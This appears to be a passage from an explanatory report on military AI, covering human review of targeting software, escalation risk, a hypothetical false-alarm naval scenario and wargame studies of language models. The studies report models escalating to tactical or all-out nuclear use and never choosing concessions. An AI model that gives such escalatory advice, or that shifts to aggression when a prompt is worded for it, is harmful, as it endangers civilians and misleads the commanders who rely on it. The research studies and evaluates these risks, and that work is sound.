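The machine in the lower rows makes half as many errors. If reviewers catch the same share of errors as before, bad strikes fall by half. If their catch rate drops to 40%, bad strikes rise by half. A test of the software alone would show only the drop in machine errors.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

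By those figures, a more accurate machine still leaves fewer errors after review, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A machine that is wrong 10% of the time would leave 16 errors per 1,000, and one that is wrong 1% of the time would leave 3. For the total to rise, the catch rate would have to fall much further than rarity alone makes it fall, because reviewers are rushed, trust the machine, or never see the evidence that would reveal the error. All three conditions seem to have been present before Minab. Nobody has published a catch rate for Maven's users, so it is impossible to say which row of the table applies to them.

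### Remedies

A second reviewer helps only if they see different evidence from the first. A second person who catches half of what the first missed would reduce the 18 bad strikes to 9, but the number may stay at 18 if both read the same database entry. The second reviewer therefore needs a recent image or a source outside the targeting system, and the authority to delay a strike.

Such a review takes less staff time than the campaign's pace suggests. Central Command's former team of ten, working 12-hour shifts and spending 20 minutes on each target, could have checked 360 targets a day, slightly more than the campaign's average. The team could have checked the first day's thousand or so targets in under three days, before the war began. A full study of civilian risk takes much longer than 20 minutes, but 20 minutes is enough to open a current image and see a football pitch.

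Warnings about the age of data are probably the easiest remedy. Software can compare today's date with the date of the last image that someone examined and hold back a fixed target if the gap exceeds, say, a year. This check would have stopped the Minab entry. It has to use the date of the evidence, because re-saving an entry doesn't update the evidence behind it. If the software flags 600 of 1,000 targets, hurried staff will learn to click past the warnings, so it works best to block each flagged target until someone adds a newer source.

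Nobody now knows how often reviewers catch errors, but planting errors would provide a measure. Airport security systems already insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners and keep them alert. A headquarters could do the same in exercises with, for example, 50 entries for schools or clinics that carry military labels. If reviewers caught 20, their catch rate would be about 40%, with a plausible range of roughly 28% to 54%, which is precise enough to show that approvals are failing. The planted entries would also make errors more common, which by Wolfe and colleagues' results should help people find the real ones. Exercises are the safer place to start because in live operations the software would have to withdraw each false entry before it could reach a weapon, and a mistake would be disastrous.

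Records of each decision would also help. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged that the September hearing address whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. A log of what the reviewer opened, and for how long, would show whether they spent 20 minutes examining a new image or four seconds looking at a list before approving.

Limits on tempo are the most contested remedy because they sacrifice some of the speed the software is meant to provide. A commander who may approve only as many strikes as reviewers can check will miss some mobile launchers, and an enemy may accept no such limit. The case for limits is much stronger for buildings. A compound that has been in the database for years will still be there tomorrow, and planners can check it long before a war. Checking the target list a month early would not give up surprise, which depends on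 when the missiles arrive.

Slowing every use of AI equally would be a mistake. In her analysis for the Washington Institute, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites a general who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false warning might make a pilot turn away unnecessarily, but that harm is small compared with the benefit of true warnings. A limit on speed could apply to attacks on fixed targets but not to these warnings or to the interception of incoming missiles.

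## Whether automated command makes escalation more likely

Speed is easiest to justify for threat warnings and missile interceptions. But if one major power reacts to a wrong warning about another, the other sees that reaction and may respond in turn, which can lead to escalation.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study for the US Air Force, separates it by cause:

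- Deliberate escalation: one side knowingly does something more severe to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. It might bomb a port to force a ceasefire.
- Inadvertent escalation: one side does something on purpose that it does not consider escalatory, but its enemy does. It might jam a satellite to protect its ships, unaware that the enemy also relies on that satellite for warning of a nuclear attack.
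- Accidental escalation: someone makes a mistake, such as bombing the wrong building or straying across a border.

The argument that automated command raises the risk is mostly about inadvertent and accidental escalation. It has four premises:

1. Faster systems leave leaders less time to verify reports and to signal restraint.
2. Two automated systems can react to each other in ways that neither side planned.
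3. A force that depends on one network gives its enemy a reason to attack that network early.
4. Conventional and nuclear forces share sensors, satellites and links, so an attack on conventional command may look like an attack on nuclear command.

The premises do not stand or fall together. Shared satellites would be a danger even if no computer ever chose a target.

### Time to check and time to hold back

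*Dangerous Thresholds* points out that any technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross escalation thresholds faster. The study found that Chinese and American doctrine both emphasised surprise, speed and deep strikes, and that neither seemed to consider how an opponent might respond in a limited war. Each side still wants to decide faster than the other. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says China's military has sought to use AI for this purpose.

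A government that holds its fire for a day gives its opponent a day to see that no second strike is coming. But if the opponent's software proposes a counterattack within a minute and a commander approves it within ten, the opponent will have decided to strike back before it could notice the restraint.

But faster analysis can also give leaders more time to decide. If a ballistic missile takes eight minutes to arrive and the staff need six to work out what the radar has detected, a leader has two minutes left. If software does the analysis in one minute, the leader has seven. Better information can also prevent misperception, and might have stopped a Patriot crew from shooting down a British jet in 2003.

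Whether leaders keep those five extra minutes depends on the task. An interceptor has a latest useful launch time, so a defender can spend the minutes before it on checking. A mobile launcher may leave at any moment, so commanders planning to strike it have a reason to use every minute saved to strike earlier. If each side also fears that the other will fire as soon as it finishes its analysis, both have a reason to fire sooner. The first premise is therefore much stronger for attack than for defence.

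### The flash crash and flash war

"Flash war" is a chain of rapid reactions between automated systems that turns a small clash into a large one before people can intervene. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Staff of the two US market regulators published their findings that September, as the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) records. The crash in share-index futures went roughly as follows:

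1. On an already nervous day, one firm set out to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, to hedge its investments.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44 in the afternoon, its orders and other traders' selling pushed the price down about 3%.
3. High-frequency trading programs began to pass contracts rapidly to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
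4. At 2:45:28 trading stopped for five seconds. When it resumed, prices stabilised, as Drum (2010) recounts.

In *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Army officer Kyle Brown, mathematician Julian Gould and military ethics scholar Jesse Hamilton apply this to war. A program built to win the next engagement may recommend a move that makes sense on its own, just as selling makes sense for one trader in a falling market. If both sides follow such advice, both can end up worse off. The three don't think human approval solves the problem. They imagine an AI system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land joining Poland to Lithuania, and offers several responses. With only minutes to decide, a commander might simply pick one.

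A simple model helps separate speed from escalation. The first move has severity 10, and each side then answers the other's last move with one r times as severe.

| Response ratio r | Severity after ten responses |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 62 |

If each response takes a day, leaders have ten days over ten responses to notice that the exchange is growing, but only ten minutes if each takes a minute. Speed shortens the time in which anyone can bring r back below 1, though it does not turn a fading exchange into a growing one. Software might also raise r, for instance by proposing more targets in each round, but no public data show whether it does.

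One large difference weakens the analogy with the stock market. The trading programs could buy and sell without human approval, while people approve each strike in Maven, and systems that can fire by themselves, such as Aegis, mostly intercept missiles. On the public evidence, a person would still have to approve every step in a chain of attacks between two major powers. The more immediate danger is that a hurried person will approve whatever the software recommends.

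The political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2024) raises a broader objection in *Wars are not accidents*, where he argues that wars rarely begin without leaders' authorisation. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers, and in April Iran fired a large salvo of drones and missiles at Israel, but neither attack led directly to full-scale war. The 2026 war with Iran also fits the argument, because it began with strikes that planners had prepared for months.

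This is a good reason to doubt that one software error would start a war between countries whose leaders want to avoid it. It is less reassuring about a war already under way, in which leaders have authorised force and commanders decide how much to use. The past cases also come from crises in which leaders had hours or days to think. They show that people often use such time well, so it is worth preserving.

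### A false track between two navies

Liao told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war. Here is a simple one. Two fleets, Blue and Red, are 300 kilometres apart near a disputed island, and neither wants to fight. Both use software that tracks objects and assigns weapons. On each side, a person must approve any attack on a ship, but the software is allowed to switch on radars, ready launchers and fire interceptors by itself.

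| Time | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Blue's software combines a stray radar echo with a copy of the same report and creates a false missile track | Blue's radar operator, by looking for a second, independent sensor |
| 10 seconds | Blue's allocation program assigns interceptors, switches on targeting radars and readies anti-ship missiles as a precaution | Blue's captain, by allowing defensive preparations only |
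| 30 seconds | Red's sensors detect the radars, and Red's program readies its own missiles | Red's watch officer, by asking what Blue may be reacting to |
| 50 seconds | Blue's sensors detect Red's preparations, and Blue's program counts them as confirmation of the attack | Blue's intelligence officer, by noticing that Red moved after Blue did |
| 90 seconds | Blue's system fires an interceptor at nothing, and Red's radar shows a missile leaving a Blue ship | Blue's captain, by overriding the launch, or Red's, by checking the missile's course |
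| 2 minutes | The software on each side recommends striking the other's launchers first | Either fleet commander, by refusing or by calling the other |
| 5 minutes | Even a missile flying at a kilometre a second from Red's fleet would have arrived by now | Anyone who checks the clock |

The worst error comes at 50 seconds. If Blue's staff put the chance of an attack at 1% before the alarm, and such a track is 20 times as likely to appear during an attack as when there is none, then by Bayes' rule the track raises the chance to 17%. If the program then treats Red's preparations as ten times as likely during an attack, its estimate rises to 67%. But Red would have reacted to Blue's radars whether or not Red had fired, so the preparations are almost worthless as evidence and the estimate should stay near 17%.

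All three kinds of escalation occur in these five minutes. The false track is an accident. Readying the anti-ship missiles is inadvertent escalation, because Blue considers it a precaution and Red does not. If a commander then accepts the recommendation to strike, the escalation is deliberate but is based on a false belief.

People have many chances to stop the sequence, which supports Lin-Greenberg's argument. If someone at each of the first six points had an even chance of stopping it, independently of the others, only one false alarm in 64 would end in an attack. But over ten such alarms in a single crisis, the chance of at least one attack would be about 15%. Trained crews should do better than even odds, but their checks are not independent, because everyone in Blue's fleet is looking at the same picture.

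The scenario also suggests two easy changes to the software. It could start only defensive preparations when a missile is incoming, which would give Red far less to worry about. It could also display both sides' actions in chronological order, so that Blue's staff can see that Red's preparations followed their own.

### The network as an early target

*Dangerous Thresholds* warns that a system becomes a tempting target if it makes a force much more dangerous but is hard to defend. Its main example is America's satellites. A shared data layer has the same two properties. China has long prepared for this kind of fight, and Demarest reports that officials in Beijing want a force that can dominate networks and strike from scattered locations.

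A fragile network can make war more likely even between cautious leaders. In a simple example, each side values peace at 100, winning a war at 60 and losing one at 0. Each knows that whoever strikes first can disable much of the other's network.

| | Fragile networks | Dispersed networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after striking first | 70% | 55% |
| Chance of winning after the enemy strikes first | 30% | 45% |
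| Expected value of striking first | 42 | 33 |
| Expected value of suffering the first strike | 18 | 27 |
| Striking first looks better if the enemy's attack is more likely than | 71% | 92% |

If the chance of an enemy attack is q, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − q) plus q times the value of suffering the first strike. With fragile networks, waiting is worth less than 42 once q exceeds 71%. With dispersed networks, a leader has to be 92% sure of an attack before striking first makes sense. The false track above could raise a frightened leader's estimate of q past 71% much more easily than past 92%.

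So the third premise depends on how engineers build the network. JADC2's supporters can fairly reply that a kill web with many sensors, links and launchers offers no single target worth starting a war over. Three large satellites are much easier to shoot down than a thousand small ones. But spreading out the network protects it better against missiles than against faults in shared software, such as the one that cut off Starlink worldwide in 2025.

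A cyberattack can also tempt an attacker because it may kill nobody and so can seem much milder than firing a missile. But the victim suddenly loses its picture of the battlefield and may reasonably assume that missiles are next.

### Shared links with nuclear command

The US military's nuclear command, control and communications system warns of a nuclear attack, lets the president confer with advisers and carries the president's orders to the forces. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that the fourth of five lines of effort in the 2022 JADC2 strategy is to integrate this system with JADC2.

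There are sensible reasons to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems. The infrared satellites that would detect a nuclear missile launch also detect conventional ones, and a president in a crisis needs to know about both. Integration here means sharing data and links, and it would not let Maven launch a nuclear weapon.

The danger is that an attack on conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Suppose Red jams a satellite because it guides Blue's conventional missiles, but the satellite is also part of Blue's nuclear warning system. Blue's leaders, seeing that warning fail in the middle of a war, can't tell whether Red wanted to stop the conventional missiles or hide a nuclear launch. They may put their nuclear forces on alert, which Red's leaders would then see.

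Defenders of shared systems can answer that nuclear command has backups, so losing one satellite would not blind it. Sharing may also protect satellites, because an enemy will hesitate to interfere with anything connected to nuclear weapons. This works only if the enemy knows which satellites are shared, and governments tend to keep that secret. *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends making clear to an opponent which acts would be seriously escalatory. The United States would have to give up some secrecy to do that for shared satellites.

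The best-known false alarm in nuclear history, which did not involve AI, occurred on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system registered five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

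Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, asked in an interview with 80,000 Hours what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. A program could have applied the same reasoning if its designers had thought of it beforehand, but Petrov worked it out on the spot. The incident shows the value of a person who is allowed to tell a superior that the machine is wrong. It does not prove that Petrov prevented a war, because he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm.

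In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will control such decisions, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

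These promises mostly cover the final decision. The American wording also covers "informing" that decision, but a president could still keep full control while relying on a language model's summary that left out how uncertain the warning was.

### Wargames with language models

Several research teams have tested whether language models escalate in simulated crises when acting as national leaders or advisers. The results are relevant when staff ask a language model for advice or AI agents draft courses of action. They don't apply to targeting software that ranks jets by fuel and distance, because it has no option to negotiate, invade or surrender.

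The first widely cited tests are now mainly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations.

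All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the whole period. In the neutral starting situation, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. It chose nuclear strikes for 0.2% of its actions there, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose none. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training, chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions.

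*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, an American AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9.

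The models' answers did not change significantly with the backgrounds given to the simulated players, even when a team of pacifists was compared with a team of "aggressive sociopaths." A staff that uses such a model to predict how a particular foreign leader will react could therefore mistake a generic answer for a prediction about that leader.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

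In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time.

Two features of Payne's games, deadlines and accidental escalation, bear directly on the argument about speed and accidents. In some games, the players were told which turn would be the last. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Its median peak on Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, rose from 175 to 900 with a deadline. The program also occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more severe one and told only that player it was an accident. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action and an accident raised it to all-out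 war.

The deadline result fits the first premise but is imperfect evidence for it. The deadlines came with different stories, as Payne acknowledges, so the stories may explain part of the change. A game that ends on turn 20 also has no later turns in which players face the consequences, whereas real leaders under time pressure expect to face them.

Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and ran every version of each scenario five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

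The inconsistency of the answers may matter more than the averages. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once sees one confident answer and no sign that asking again might produce the opposite.

The share of nuclear options also varied with the country the adviser worked for. Averaged over the models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference isn't necessarily an error, since real nuclear doctrines differ. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would be more cautious or more consistent.

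Even the language of the question can change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models made one decision in the last round of a game over a fictional resource. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and a launch would win the game without risk of retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

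Other tests found much less escalation. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose the option "escalate" only once in more than 700 decisions about international disputes. They usually chose to negotiate or match the other side's move. Each decision was separate and included a moderate option, while Payne's models had to beat an opponent over many turns. The gap between this result and Payne's 95% of games is probably due more to the set-up than to the models.

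That sensitivity can also be used to reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they asked it to think about de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57% and nuclear actions disappeared. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

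This result shows that a user can make a model more cautious by adding fewer than 50 words. It does not show that the advice was better, because the game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A user who wants an aggressive plan could presumably push the model the other way with as few words. Newer models have replaced all the ones in these tests, so the exact rates are out of date. The tests are still useful because they show that a model's advice can depend on wording, deadlines and chance, which a military should check for before it lets any model advise in a crisis.

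### What Washington and Beijing have said

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement was the first of its kind by the two countries, but it did not cover warning systems, conventional weapons or the advice that leaders receive, and it set up no way to check compliance.

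The November 2026 understanding is broader and vaguer. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent also said that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes.

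VOA reports that none of this was in a written statement from the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both versions, and the Xinhua passage it quotes does not mention military operations.

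Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a "major" operation and how much a person has to do. The opening attack on Iran, including the strike on the school in Minab, would have complied with the understanding as Bessent described it, because people approved the attack. In the false-track scenario, the readied launchers and the stray interceptor would probably also comply, since neither is a major operation.

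The understanding still has some value because it gives officials on both sides a reason to raise the subject and makes it more awkward for either to announce a fully automated strike force. But nobody wrote it down, so the two sides could easily remember it differently, and the two published accounts already differ.

### Hotlines, incident channels and pauses

A treaty that limited military AI would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz compare it with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can detect from outside whether a person or a program approved a strike, and a software update could switch from one to the other overnight. Even nuclear limits are weakening. New START, which capped American and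 Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without agreed limits on weapons. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them.

In the false-track scenario, a call from Blue might stop Red's preparations, but only if Red answers and believes the message. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Even if Red answered, it would have reason to doubt Blue, since a real attacker would also claim a false alarm. Payne's simulation includes this problem, because only the side that suffers an accident knows that it was one.

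An incident channel can deal with part of that if the two sides agree beforehand on what a message contains. Blue might report the time and place of the error, name the action its software took and announce a step that Red can verify, such as switching off its targeting radars within a minute. A link between the two fleets would work better than one between capitals because the whole scenario lasts five minutes.

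In 2014 the United States, China and other Pacific countries adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, which advises captains not to point weapons or targeting radars at other ships. The code was written for people, but the two sides could also extend it to software, which should not aim them at other ships unless an officer approves.

After 2010, stock market regulators added "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a single share when its price moves too fast. Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest a treaty that would build a similar pause into all military AI. A measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and the types of weapon in use, would trigger the pause. Attacks would then stop or slow down, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

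They acknowledge the main difficulties. No authority can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can halt every trader at once. An aggressor could also stay just below the threshold that triggers a pause, or seize an island and then welcome the pause. They accept that a defender might lose some ground and argue that this is better than a wider war, though the defender may disagree.

Either navy could adopt a narrower pause without a treaty. Outside a declared war, its software would hold any recommendation to attack ships for five minutes after a first missile alarm, while interceptors remained free to fire. In the scenario above, five minutes would have been long enough to see that no missile was coming. In a real attack, the pause would delay the defender's counterattack, and some of the launchers the defender meant to hit might be gone by then.
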